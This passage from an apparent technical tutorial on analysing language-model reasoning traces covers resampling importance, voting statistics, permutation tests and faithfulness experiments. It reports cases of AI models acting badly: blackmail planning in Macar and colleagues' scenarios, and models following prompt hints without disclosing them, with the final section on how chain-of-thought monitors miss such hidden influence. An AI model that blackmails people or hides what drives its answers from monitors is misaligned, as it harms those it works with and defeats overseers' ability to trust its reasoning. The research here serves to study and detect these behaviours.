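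This works only if a correct rollout proves that the prefix contains no error. That assumption fails for Trace D under the values above, because 60% of rollouts recover after the 21. The search would treat the mistaken step as correct and place the error later. Reasoning models often correct themselves, so the method is better at finding the point after which none of their rollouts recover than at finding their first mistake.

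The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for tokens that change the chance of success. The program compares the chance of success at the two ends of a segment. If the two values are close, it drops the segment; otherwise, it splits the segment and repeats the comparison on each part. This finds every such token only if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout. If it starts at 0.9, falls to 0.2 and recovers to 0.9, the program stops after the first comparison and misses both changes.

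The chance of success often changes erratically along a reasoning trace. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) plotted it for traces on AIME problems and found sharp drops where the model went off on a tangent and sharp rises where it had an insight. Tangents were more frequent in reasoning models, whose long traces make a binary search most attractive.

A simpler search works under weaker conditions. Suppose the share for 147 is above one half at the start of D and below one half at the end. If a program repeatedly splits the trace in two and keeps the part where the share starts above one half and ends below it, it will find a step where the share crosses one half, whatever the share does elsewhere. But there may be several such crossings, and the change at that step may be tiny if the share declines slowly. Estimates close to one half can also make the program keep the wrong part,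 so those prefixes need extra rollouts.

### The scores from *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues use the same kind of rollouts but compare all the answers, not just one. Their resampling importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers when the model rewrites a sentence ($p$) and when the sentence stays in place ($q$):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

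Suppose the shares before step M of trace D are 0.92 for 147, 0.03 for 126 and 0.05 for everything else, and after it they are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The score for step M is then 1.94. A later step that corrected the mistake and restored the original shares would score 2.62. Both scores are positive, so unlike the sign of the advantage, they don't show whether a step leads towards an answer or away from it.

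Du and colleagues also object that the score can rise when only irrelevant answers change. If 147 stays at 0.5 while two wrong answers swap shares of 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.42 but the advantage for 147 is 0. This sensitivity can be useful when one of the wrong answers is the other trace's conclusion, because the change is then part of what we want to explain, although the advantage for that answer would show it too.

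Resampling importance can also understate how much the answer depends on a sentence, because the model may write nearly the same sentence again. The counterfactual importance score therefore uses only rollouts in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, as measured by embeddings.

The same distinction applies to advantages. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the model writes this particular step at this point. Du and colleagues prove that the difference between the step's value and the average value of all other possible steps is

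$$\frac{\text{advantage}_t}{1-p_t}$$

Suppose that in trace A, the model writes the correct list of multiples 90% of the time, and doing so raises the value from 0.92 to 0.98. The step's advantage is only 0.06, but it does 0.6 better than the average alternative. Trace D's version of the step has a 3% probability and an advantage of −0.82, and it does 0.85 worse than the average alternative. Measured by advantage, the step that separates the two traces is consequential in D but not in A. To find that step, it is better to resample the trace with the less expected answer.

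Counterfactual importance is harder to measure. In the example, only about 10 of 100 rollouts would contain a different step, so the standard error of their average value would be about 0.15. The embeddings also represent numbers poorly, so the program might treat a list that ends in 18 and one that ends in 21 as the same sentence. It would then exclude the rollouts that contain D's mistake.

On difficult mathematics problems, sentences that make plans or express doubt had higher counterfactual importance than calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and forced it to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. Both results can be true because a calculation may supply the number needed for an immediate answer even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation nearly certain.

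A deleted idea can also return later in the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they have to resample before its content stops reappearing. They then recalculate its importance using only rollouts in which the content never reappears. In their blackmail scenarios, the original importance score was similar for all types of sentence. With this stricter score, sentences that planned the blackmail had a clear effect, while those about the model's own survival had almost none. The stricter score is better for a result such as the 63, which the model is likely to work out again if it is deleted.

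### The exchange test

Resampling one trace shows that a step changes its answer, but not that the step explains the difference from the other trace. To test that, a researcher can put the step from one trace into the other and resample the ending. A and D have identical text before M, so comparing the rollouts after each version of M is enough. B and D are more informative because B performs M before T. Assumed shares of rollouts that end in 147 might be:

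| Text before the step | With B's version (63) | With D's version (84) |
|---|---|---|
| B's opening words | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| D's first step | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Swapping the step changes the share by 0.82 to 0.88, while swapping the text before it changes the share by at most 0.05, so the difference between the answers comes from the step. If the shares depended on the row, the cause would lie earlier in the trace. If the step had an effect in only one row, that effect would depend on the preceding text, for instance because one trace later checks its list and the other doesn't.

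A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its context. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas into traces that led to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other traces, including traces by the same model, had almost no effect on the outcome. When the researchers instead resampled at that point and kept a new sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the behaviour disappeared completely.

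This suggests a better version of the exchange test. After D's first step, a researcher can sample several hundred second steps, separate those that list six multiples from those that include 21, and resample the ending after each kind. These steps fit their context because the model generated them there. Sampling single steps takes little compute, and only the selected steps need full rollouts. If the model never generates the other trace's step at that point, the two traces probably diverged earlier.

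### When no single step decides

All these methods work best if one step causes the difference, but often no single step does. Du and colleagues took traces with incorrect answers and tracked how the share of rollouts ending in each trace's own answer changed from step to step. They call a rise sudden if a single step accounts for at least half of it, and gradual otherwise.

| Model | Gradual | Sudden | High from the first step |
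|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 models, thinking mode off | 39–46% | 48–56% | 1–3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode on | 59% | 24% | 12.4% |

In the thinking model, only about a quarter of the wrong answers had a single step that accounted for most of the rise. But a "gradual" rise can consist of a few clear jumps. A value that goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 counts as gradual, although each of the three steps is consequential. The result is stronger evidence against looking for one decisive step than against looking for a few. It also comes from only one small thinking model, and the researchers left out its longest traces.

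Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when a hint in the prompt led a model to a wrong answer. They added longer and longer parts of the trace to a prompt without the hint, and the share of rollouts with the hinted answer usually rose gradually.

Correct traces often have no turning point. For Qwen3-1.7B, 24% of traces were likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards with thinking mode off, and 61% with it on. When one of these traces disagrees with a wrong one, the explanation is more likely to be in the wrong trace.

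Many small risks can also add up. If each token $t$ has a chance $h_t$ of being replaced by one that changes the outcome, the chance that the model gets through the whole text without such a change is

$$\prod_t(1-h_t)$$

With 40 tokens and a risk of 3% at each, the survival rate is about 0.30. Bigelow and colleagues report average survival rates of 0.13 to 0.33 across their seven tasks. (Their printed formula multiplies the risks themselves, which would give values near 1, so the figures presumably come from the standard version above.) Two runs can therefore easily end differently even if the risk at each token is small.

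Sometimes a trace's reasoning ends without settling the answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes "fragile success", in which a trace gives the correct answer although another answer is more likely at the end of its reasoning. In such a case, two traces could contain equally good reasoning and differ only in the random sampling of the final answer.

Even a clear turning point may not be a mistake. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives the example of an equation that a model can solve by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model is more likely to succeed with the first. Resampling would correctly show that choosing the second lowers the chance of success, but a reader would find no error in that step.

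### Cheaper ways to choose candidates

The other methods can help by suggesting which steps to resample. Reading the trace is the most obvious one, but the text is a poor guide to which steps matter. Du and colleagues gave language models the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step from it, and asked how much that step changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer. They scored each model by how well it ranked the consequential steps above the others. Guessing scores about 0.02.

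The labels come from a limited number of rollouts, so even a perfect judge couldn't score 1. To estimate a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, the researchers used the labels from one half of the rollouts to predict those from the other half, which scored about 0.6. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of that. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, so today's strongest models might do even better.

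The researchers also trained models they call critics to predict the prefix values. The critics did much better, but mainly on traces with wrong answers. The table gives the range across critics and two test sets.

| | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' score | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–72% | 8–29% |

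In a wrong trace of 200 steps, the critic's top choice would be a consequential step more than half the time. Part of this success may be trivial, because the consequential step in a wrong trace is often the one that states the final answer. That step may show when the model settled on the answer, but not why it chose that answer.

These judges saw only one trace at a time. A judge that sees two traces has the easier task of finding where their content first differs. In *Learning from Contrasts*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to find the first step at which the logic of a wrong trace departs from that of a correct one. They report 92% accuracy when they divided the traces into steps and 64% when they divided them into sentences. The figures come from preliminary tests on mathematics problems, and both traces in each pair came from the same tree search, so some pairs may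 have shared their opening steps. The result is a good reason to use a judge to find candidate steps, but it doesn't show that the first difference in content changes the likely answer.

Step alignment finds differences in content with less work, but in long traces it produces too many candidates. A dependency graph can help narrow them down by ranking steps that lead to the answer above those that don't. Removing the lower-ranked steps is risky, because if the graph is missing even one arrow, they could include the step that made the conclusions differ.

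Activations are less useful for this purpose because paths to correct and incorrect answers separate most clearly near the end of the trace, often after the step that caused the split. Bogdan and colleagues tested two other signals from inside the model: how strongly certain parts of the model attend to a sentence, and how much later sentences change when the model can't attend to it. Their correlations with the effects that resampling measured were only 0.22 and 0.20, so a researcher could use them to break ties between candidate steps, but not to exclude any.

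For two traces of about 144 steps, one practical approach is to take the one with the wrong answer, sample 50 rollouts from every twelfth prefix, and then test every step in the interval with the largest change. This takes about 24 prefixes and 1,200 rollouts, compared with more than 7,000 rollouts for testing every step of the trace. Candidates from step alignment or a judge that lie outside this interval need separate tests, since a coarse grid can miss a drop that quickly reverses. The researcher should then measure the best candidate again with about 200 new rollouts on each side, which reduces the standard error to 0.05 or less. New rollouts are essential because choosing the largest of many noisy changes exaggerates its size. In Du and colleagues' data, the changes found by separate tests shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size when measured again.

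## Checking whether repeated answers rest on the same reasoning

A model that gives the same answer ten times shows answer consistency, but it shows reasoning consistency only if all ten traces reach that answer in the same way. Traces A, B and C all end in 147, but only A and B share an approach.

Sun and colleagues call these two properties outcome consistency and trace consistency. Their formula for outcome consistency depends only on whether the answers in different languages are all correct or all wrong, so seven different wrong answers would count as consistent. Measuring the share of pairs with matching answers avoids this problem.

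### What a majority vote measures

Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples several traces and returns the most common answer. If $y_i$ is the final answer of trace $i$, the result is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i=y]$$

The formula doesn't include the traces themselves, so the result would be the same if each trace consisted only of its last line. Voting still worked well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a rise from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K when answers were chosen by a vote over 40 traces of Google's PaLM 540B. Correct answers all match, while wrong answers often differ from one another, so the correct answer can win the vote even when the model is right only 30% of the time. But as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) points out, a model can also reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, and the vote counts that answer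 just the same.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures how much errors scatter with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular answer $a$, then

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With six wrong answers, of which four are 126 and the other two are different numbers, $C$ is 12/30, or 0.4.

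This index tells us how much an agreement is worth. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. If two of its answers match, the probability that they are correct is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2C}$$

With $p=0.7$ and $C=0.1$, the probability that an answer is correct when two attempts agree on it is 0.98. With $p=0.2$ and $C=0.8$, it is 0.07, which is lower than the 0.2 for a single answer. So agreement can be strong evidence for an answer or evidence against it, and someone who sees only the answers usually can't tell which.

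Wrong answers repeat more often when models reason at length. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, with thinking mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the result. The collision index, which measures how often wrong answers repeat, was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, for example, the smaller model scored 0.51 with thinking on and 0.38 with it off. The models made fewer errors with thinking on, so the two averages covered different questions. But the pattern also held on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

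This didn't make voting less useful overall, because thinking mode also left fewer questions on which a vote could go wrong. Under half of the answers were correct on 13.6% of questions with thinking on and 36.9% with it off.

On those questions, more votes can lower accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies cases where a model's most likely answer is wrong, so extra samples reinforce it. According to Althoubi's summary, voting reduced expected accuracy on 56.6% of a set of graduate-level science questions for one of the two models tested and 65.7% for the other. These percentages are the share of questions affected, not the size of the loss. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, voting can lower its expected accuracy on that question by at most 10 points.

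### Independent support and repeated mistakes

Different routes are valuable because a mistake in one doesn't necessarily affect the other. If A's answer is wrong, C would agree with it only if an unrelated error produced the same number.

A standard formula expresses the cost of shared errors. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $N$ voters, their votes are worth about as much as

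$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. The value can never exceed $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten (*Odds Law*, 2026). *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples from one model. At 0.53, no number of samples would be worth two independent votes.

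These correlations arise across a set of questions because some questions are harder than others. On any single question, each new trace is an independent draw from the same model. More draws show more reliably which answer the model is most likely to give, but they can't show that this answer is right.

There is good evidence that matching wrong answers usually come from the same mistake. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 traces per competition mathematics problem. One problem asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a parabola. All 32 traces found the two critical values, which give radii of 9 and 41 and a sum of 50, but some then went wrong, and each wrong answer came from a different misunderstanding. Nine traces kept only the 9 because they assumed that the circle touches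 the parabola only at the minimum distance. Four kept only the 41, and six allowed negative radii and got a sum of 0.

For a broader test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash whether pairs of wrong traces failed because of the same logical error. In 94% of 127 problems, pairs with the same wrong answer shared an error more often than pairs with different wrong answers. Gemini could see the final answers, so matching answers may have encouraged it to find a shared error. However, traces with the same wrong answer also shared more three-word phrases, a measure that doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment.

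Methods with no calculations in common aren't always independent either, because they can rely on the same misreading of the question. If the model misread "from 1 to 20" as stopping at 19, subtraction would give 190 − 63 = 127, and pairing would also give 127 (3 + 9 + 15 + 21 + 27 + 33, plus the unpaired 19).

*Model Capability Dominates* tested whether voters make less similar mistakes in competition mathematics when each is assigned a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Assigning strategies failed, and the accuracy of each single attempt mattered much more. This is another reason for caution, but an assigned strategy may suit a problem badly, so agreement between methods the model chose itself could still be informative. A direct test would take pairs of traces with matching answers and compare, on equally hard questions, how often the answer is right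 when the traces share an approach and when they don't.

### The within-and-between test

Suppose we add "look for a pattern" to our problem and want to know whether the model now reasons differently. Comparing one trace from each prompt can't settle this, because two traces from the same prompt also differ. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which accuracy still changed by more than ten percentage points between runs at that setting. The paper distinguishes identical text on every run from a stable distribution of outputs. A claim that a prompt changes the reasoning is about the distribution, so we need several traces per prompt to test it.

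With ten traces from each prompt, there are 45 pairs within each condition and 100 pairs between them. The test statistic is the average distance between conditions minus the average distance within them:

$$\Delta=\bar d_{\text{between}}-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within 1}}+\bar d_{\text{within 2}}}{2}$$

Any distance measure from the earlier sections works here. For example, let the distance be 0 if two traces share an approach and 1 if they don't. Suppose the plain prompt produces eight traces that use subtraction and two that use pairing, while the changed prompt produces two that use subtraction and eight that use pairing.

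| Pairs | Number | With different approaches | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the plain prompt | 45 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Within the changed prompt | 45 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Between the prompts | 100 | 68 | 0.68 |

$\Delta$ is about 0.32. The 190 distances are not independent observations, so a standard test isn't a valid way to check whether chance could produce a difference this large. Such a test, comparing 68 out of 100 with 32 out of 90, would give a p-value below 0.00001.

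That p-value is far too small because the pairs are not independent. Each trace belongs to 19 pairs, so one unusual trace changes 19 distances. In this example, the approaches of the 20 traces determine all 190 distances, so there are only 20 observations.

A permutation test respects this by shuffling the condition labels of whole traces. A program assigns "plain" to ten of the twenty traces at random and "changed" to the rest, then recalculates $\Delta$ from the same 190 distances. It must not shuffle the distances themselves, because that would break the links between pairs that share a trace. After many shuffles, the p-value is

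$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with }\Delta\text{ at least as large as observed}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}$$

Here we can count all 184,756 ways to assign the labels. Of these, 4,252 give a $\Delta$ of 0.32 or more, so $p$ is 0.023. The difference is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than under the other test. With seven subtractions against three, $p$ would be 0.18. Three traces per condition can never be enough for the usual threshold of 0.05. There are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two conditions gives the same $\Delta$, so the smallest possible $p$ is 2/20, or 0.1.

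*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows the same problem in real data from LLM judges, which cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. The z-score was 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, when every vote counted as a separate observation, but it fell to 1.52 when each pair of responses counted as one.

If the test covers several questions, the program should shuffle labels only among traces for the same question and average $\Delta$ over the questions. We should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, as Sun and colleagues and Althoubi do. If the claim is about reasoning behind the same answer, we should also compare only traces that end in that answer. Otherwise, a prompt could produce a large $\Delta$ just by changing the answers.

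The two within-condition averages are worth reporting separately because a hint might mainly make the traces vary less, for example by making a model settle on one approach that it already used half the time.

### Testing the effect of language

Sun and colleagues ran a related control for their comparison of languages. They had Claude Opus 4.6 reword English questions, then used $S$, their score for shared step content, to compare the traces for the original and reworded versions. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three of their benchmarks.

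For 272 of 337 questions (81%), the two English traces agreed more closely with each other than the English trace did, on average, with its counterparts in other languages. The mean difference in $S$ was 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.103). The calibration favoured same-language pairs by at most 0.024, too little to explain this difference. Changing the language therefore affected the traces more than rewording the question did.

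This control provides only part of the baseline. The researchers generated one trace per version at temperature zero and never ran the same prompt twice, so we don't know how much of the difference between two English traces is ordinary variation. They also had no second trace in the other languages. If a model's Hindi traces vary a lot among themselves, an English trace and a Hindi trace could be far apart without any consistent difference between the languages. Ten traces in each language would distinguish a consistent difference from ordinary variation.

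The same paper tests whether low similarity can reveal shared errors. Among 11,401 English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs with matching answers, 225 shared a wrong answer. The quarter of pairs with the lowest $S$ contained 44.0% of these errors, compared with 28.9% for the quarter with the lowest whole-answer similarity and an expected 25% for a random quarter. A reviewer checking the lowest-$S$ quarter would read about 29 pairs for each error found, instead of about 51 when choosing pairs at random.

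Traces with shared errors were less alike than usual, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that identical reasoning repeats mistakes, because the two studies made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared matching wrong answers with different wrong answers, while Sun and colleagues compared matching wrong answers with matching correct ones.

Difficulty also explains most of the second result. Average $S$ for correct pairs rose from 0.526 on questions answered correctly in only two of the seven languages to 0.579 on those answered correctly in all seven. When the researchers compared correct and incorrect pairs from equally hard questions, the difference in $S$ fell by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. They note that this adjustment may also remove some of the real effect. Low similarity is therefore a reasonable way to choose which answers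 to check first, but mainly because it points to hard questions.

### Agreement among twenty traces

Revalor and colleagues turn the distances between traces into a single score for each question. They sample twenty traces, calculate the graph distance for all 190 pairs, and define coherence as

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{1}{1+\bar d}$$

An average distance of 0.25 gives a coherence of 0.8. The paper presents coherence as a measure of uncertainty, which is confusing because a high score means the traces agree.

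They then compared coherence with faithfulness, which they measured by giving the model more and more of a trace and checking when it could state the answer. If it could do so before the end, they counted the trace as less faithful. Across three models and five datasets, coherence correlated negatively with faithfulness in 14 of 15 settings, so questions with more similar traces tended to have less faithful ones.

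Revalor and colleagues attribute this to models confidently repeating the same flawed shortcut. Easy questions could produce the same pattern, though. If a model can answer correctly right away, its twenty traces will probably look alike, and it won't need the full trace. Comparing questions of similar difficulty, as Sun and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

The program can also use the same distances to select an answer, by picking the most central trace instead of taking a majority vote. This is mainly the trace with the greatest total similarity to the others, but the program also gives some weight to how many other traces contain similar facts. Compared with majority voting, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 9.0 on medical exam questions. Phi-4's results ranged from significantly worse on GSM8K to 2.5 points better on reading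 comprehension. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better or the same, but none of its differences were significant.

In return, the selected traces were more often sound. A person and Gemini 3 Pro examined questions where only one of the two methods got the right answer. On average, 79.5% of the central-trace wins rested on sound reasoning, compared with 57.6% of the voting wins. However, a central-trace win counted as sound if the selected trace was sound, while a voting win needed most of the traces behind it to be sound. Of the 13 settings that allowed a comparison, the central trace did better in 7, tied in 3 and did worse in 3.

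Centrality also favors repetition. If twelve traces make the same mistake and eight reach the right answer by different routes, the most central trace will probably be one of the twelve. That trace would be useful for showing a reader a typical explanation, but choosing by centrality doesn't account for the extra support an answer gets when a second method also reaches it.

When all the traces use one method, a researcher can ask the model for another. Revalor and colleagues showed models the central trace and told them not to reuse its steps or conclusion. On StrategyQA, accuracy mostly stayed the same, but faithfulness fell in 43% of cases for Llama, 55% for Phi-4 and 15% for DeepSeek-R1. A model may keep its answer and write a new argument for it, so a second method given on request supports the answer less than one that appeared unprompted.

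*GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to predict correctness rather than faithfulness. It samples several traces (nine is recommended) and merges two steps if an entailment model finds that each follows from the other. The merged graph is wide if the traces take many different steps at the same stage. The best version combines the graph's shape with the model's uncertainty about each token. For Qwen3-4B, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.80 on MATH-500, and beat 45 other measures.

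Similar traces can thus be a sign that the answer is correct and that the reasoning is less faithful, as we would expect on an easy question. But the graph also includes the final answers as points, so it becomes more complex when the answers disagree. The result therefore doesn't show how much the reasoning adds to what we already learn from how the answers are split.

Someone who only wants to know which answer to trust may not need to compare traces. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each trace partway through and has the model rewrite the rest. The model reached the same answer again more often when the original answer was correct than when it was wrong. Voting that gave more weight to reproducible answers matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

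### Mapping a thousand traces

With hundreds of traces, a map of their shared steps is more useful than a list of pairwise distances. An exploratory forum study built such maps from 1,000 traces per problem, using the term "global chain of thought" for each collection of traces. A program split the traces into small pieces and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "1 + 2 = 3" and "2 + 1 = 3", so that each trace became a path from group to group.

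The first version merged any two pieces that were similar enough. This caused semantic drift, in which each piece in a group resembled the next but the first and last had almost nothing in common. The revised version merged pieces only if every pair in the new group had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. A language model then decided the borderline cases. The resulting maps were about one thirty-fifth the size of the original traces.

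To test whether the maps preserved anything useful, the researchers used them to predict how often a partial trace would lead to the right answer. They compared its path with those of the 1,000 traces and averaged the outcomes of the 20 best matches. They took the true rates from 150 rollouts per partial trace. On six test puzzles, the method had the lowest average error, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro with 20 example traces. However, no method did much better than always guessing 50%, and several did worse.

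To make a coarser map of the strategies the model used, Gemini read about 100 traces and listed the strategies with typical keywords for each. A program then searched all the traces for those keywords. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model could convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two, or count four binary digits for each base-16 digit and subtract one for the leading zero. In many traces, the model switched between the two methods several times to check the result.

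Two traces that each use the same two methods would count as having the same approach. But each already contains a cross-check between the methods, so their agreement deserves more trust than agreement between two traces that share a single method.

### Choosing a method for this use

An LLM judge that groups traces by approach is the best starting point for finding out whether matching answers have separate support. It addresses the question directly, and Lee and colleagues' version mostly matched human labels. Judging twenty traces would take only four requests. The judge should also be instructed to record when a trace checks its answer by a second method.

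Two groups of traces can still depend on the same intermediate result. A dependency graph for one trace from each group would show this, and if there are only a few graphs, someone can check the arrows by hand. Neither method will reveal a misreading of the question that all the traces share, so a person should also compare each trace's restatement of the problem with the original question.

Step alignment is better suited to the within-and-between test because it gives a graded distance for all 190 pairs with little computation and returns the same result every time. However, a small p-value shows only that the conditions differ in whatever the distance measures. With $S$, that could be how the traces are divided into steps rather than the reasoning. Repeating the test with the judge's groups would help rule this out, as long as the judge doesn't know which prompt produced each trace.

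Embeddings of whole traces are a poor choice for either purpose. Liu and colleagues compared 403 pairs of traces with different answers to the same problem, and 76.4% had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

Activations are also hard to use here because they depend on the prompt as well as the reasoning. A permutation test on them could show a significant difference between two prompts that differ only in a polite phrase.

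## Detecting reasoning that the traces do not show

The model can write exactly the same trace A whether it did the arithmetic or followed a hint in its prompt, such as "a teacher thinks the answer is 147". Detecting the hint's influence therefore takes more than comparing texts.

### Four cases

Let two computations count as the same if the same information determines the answer through the same kind of procedure. This gives four cases.

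| | Same computation | Different computation |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | trace A twice, from the same prompt | trace A twice, once from arithmetic and once from the hint |
| Different text | A and B, if the model found the 63 in the same way | A and C, if the model really added the pairs in C |

Comparing the text of the traces can identify the row but not the column. For example, if both prompts contained the hint, the model could have taken 147 from it before writing anything, then written a subtraction in one trace and a pairing in the other. A and C would look like independent support for 147, although both answers came from the hint.

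You can't identify the column from the length of a trace either. A looped language model runs its activations through the same layers several times before writing each token, so it can do more computation without writing more text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two such models on eight tasks, and trace length stayed fairly stable on most of them. The paper also measured monitorability, or how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of the model's behaviour from its trace. When the number of loops rose from four to eight, changes in length correlated only weakly with changes in monitorability (0.25, p = 0.17), but with 32 comparisons, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.55.

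A paired experiment can provide evidence of reasoning that the traces do not show. The researcher changes one thing, such as a cue in the prompt or a passage in the trace, keeps everything else fixed, and compares both the answers and the traces. Because the researcher knows what changed, they can check whether the trace reflects it. A probe adds a different kind of evidence by letting the researcher compare the text with the model's activations at the same point.

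*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (which steps it took to get there). Cues test influence, while edits and probes mostly test process.

### Adding a cue to the prompt

In the simplest cue experiment, a model answers the same question with and without a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace omits a cause of the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) both used this design. According to Du and colleagues, models in both studies frequently followed the hint without mentioning it.

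Du and colleagues used the same design to test whether the reasoning still affects the answer when the hint is present. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 examples from Scruples, a dataset of moral judgments about personal stories. They chose stories whose author was, by strong consensus, in the wrong, then added a hint suggesting the opposite. The model gave the hinted answer on 37% of the examples without the hint and on 95% with it.

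By these figures, at least 58 of every 95 answers that matched the cue (61%) must be due to it, but up to 37 could have been the same without it. The uncued run is necessary because counting every matching answer whose trace omits the cue would overstate the cue's hidden influence.

The researchers then sampled rollouts from every step to find consequential steps, meaning those that change the prefix value by more than 0.1. They found at least one in 58% of the ordinary responses but only 15% of the cued ones. The difference persisted among examples where the model had not already agreed with the cue. In one cued example that they plot, the prefix value stays close to 1 throughout, so the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

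This measure can detect when a trace openly discusses the expert's opinion but has no effect on the answer, because the prompt alone had already determined it. A search for mentions of the cue would miss such cases.

A lack of consequential steps does not prove hidden reasoning, since 42% of the ordinary responses had none. In an example from Du and colleagues, a strong model evaluating a logical expression reaches the right answer from every prefix, so no step changes the prefix value, even though the answer logically depends on those steps. The evidence for the cue's influence is the drop from 58% to 15% in the share of responses with consequential steps, not their absence from any one trace. The experiment also used one small model and questions that require no calculation, so the effect may be smaller in long mathematical solutions.

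Random variation can also look like an effect of the cue. If an answer's share rises from 50% to 55% with 20 samples per prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so there may be no effect for the trace to explain. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter that makes such tests less sensitive to cases dominated by noise. The filter uses cross-fitting, which generally means selecting cases with one part of the data and measuring the effect with another.

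They also release code for a score called g-mean², usually defined as the share of positive cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that catches 80% of the answers caused by a cue and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.72.

### Rewording or shortening the trace

Another approach is to keep the prompt the same, edit the trace, and have the model continue from the edited version. The interpretation of the result depends on the edit. Lanham and colleagues used tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

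| Change to the trace | If the answer survives | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps but keep their content | the model didn't need the exact wording | the wording mattered, or the new version lost some content |
| Cut the trace short | the model didn't need the rest | the model needed the rest, or the interruption disrupted it |
| Change a result, such as 63 to 84 | the model ignored or corrected the change | the model used the written result |

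Getting the same answer after rewording a trace is only weak evidence that the trace is faithful. A faithful trace should pass this test, but so should trace A when the hint determined its answer, because the test detects only information carried by the choice of words. Getting the same answer after cutting the trace short is more informative because it suggests that the model could already answer at that point. But the model may have worked out the missing steps internally after the cut, so this doesn't show that it already had the answer when it wrote the original trace.

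Combining an edit with a cue gives a clearer result. The table shows assumed shares of continuations that end in 147 after the model receives the sum of the multiples.

| Sum in the trace | No hint in the prompt | Hint of 147 in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 84 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Changing the sum lowers the share by 0.78 without the hint but by only 0.14 with it. This suggests that the hint has largely replaced the written sum as the basis for the answer, but the hint may instead have made the model notice the wrong sum and correct it. Reading the continuations would help distinguish these explanations. If most of them include a correction, the model is still using its written reasoning.

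A trace can be unnecessary in one prompt and influential in another. Macar and colleagues found that a trace written under a hint can still push the model towards the hinted answer after the hint is removed. Du and colleagues kept the cue in the prompt, and most traces added nothing to it. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results are compatible.

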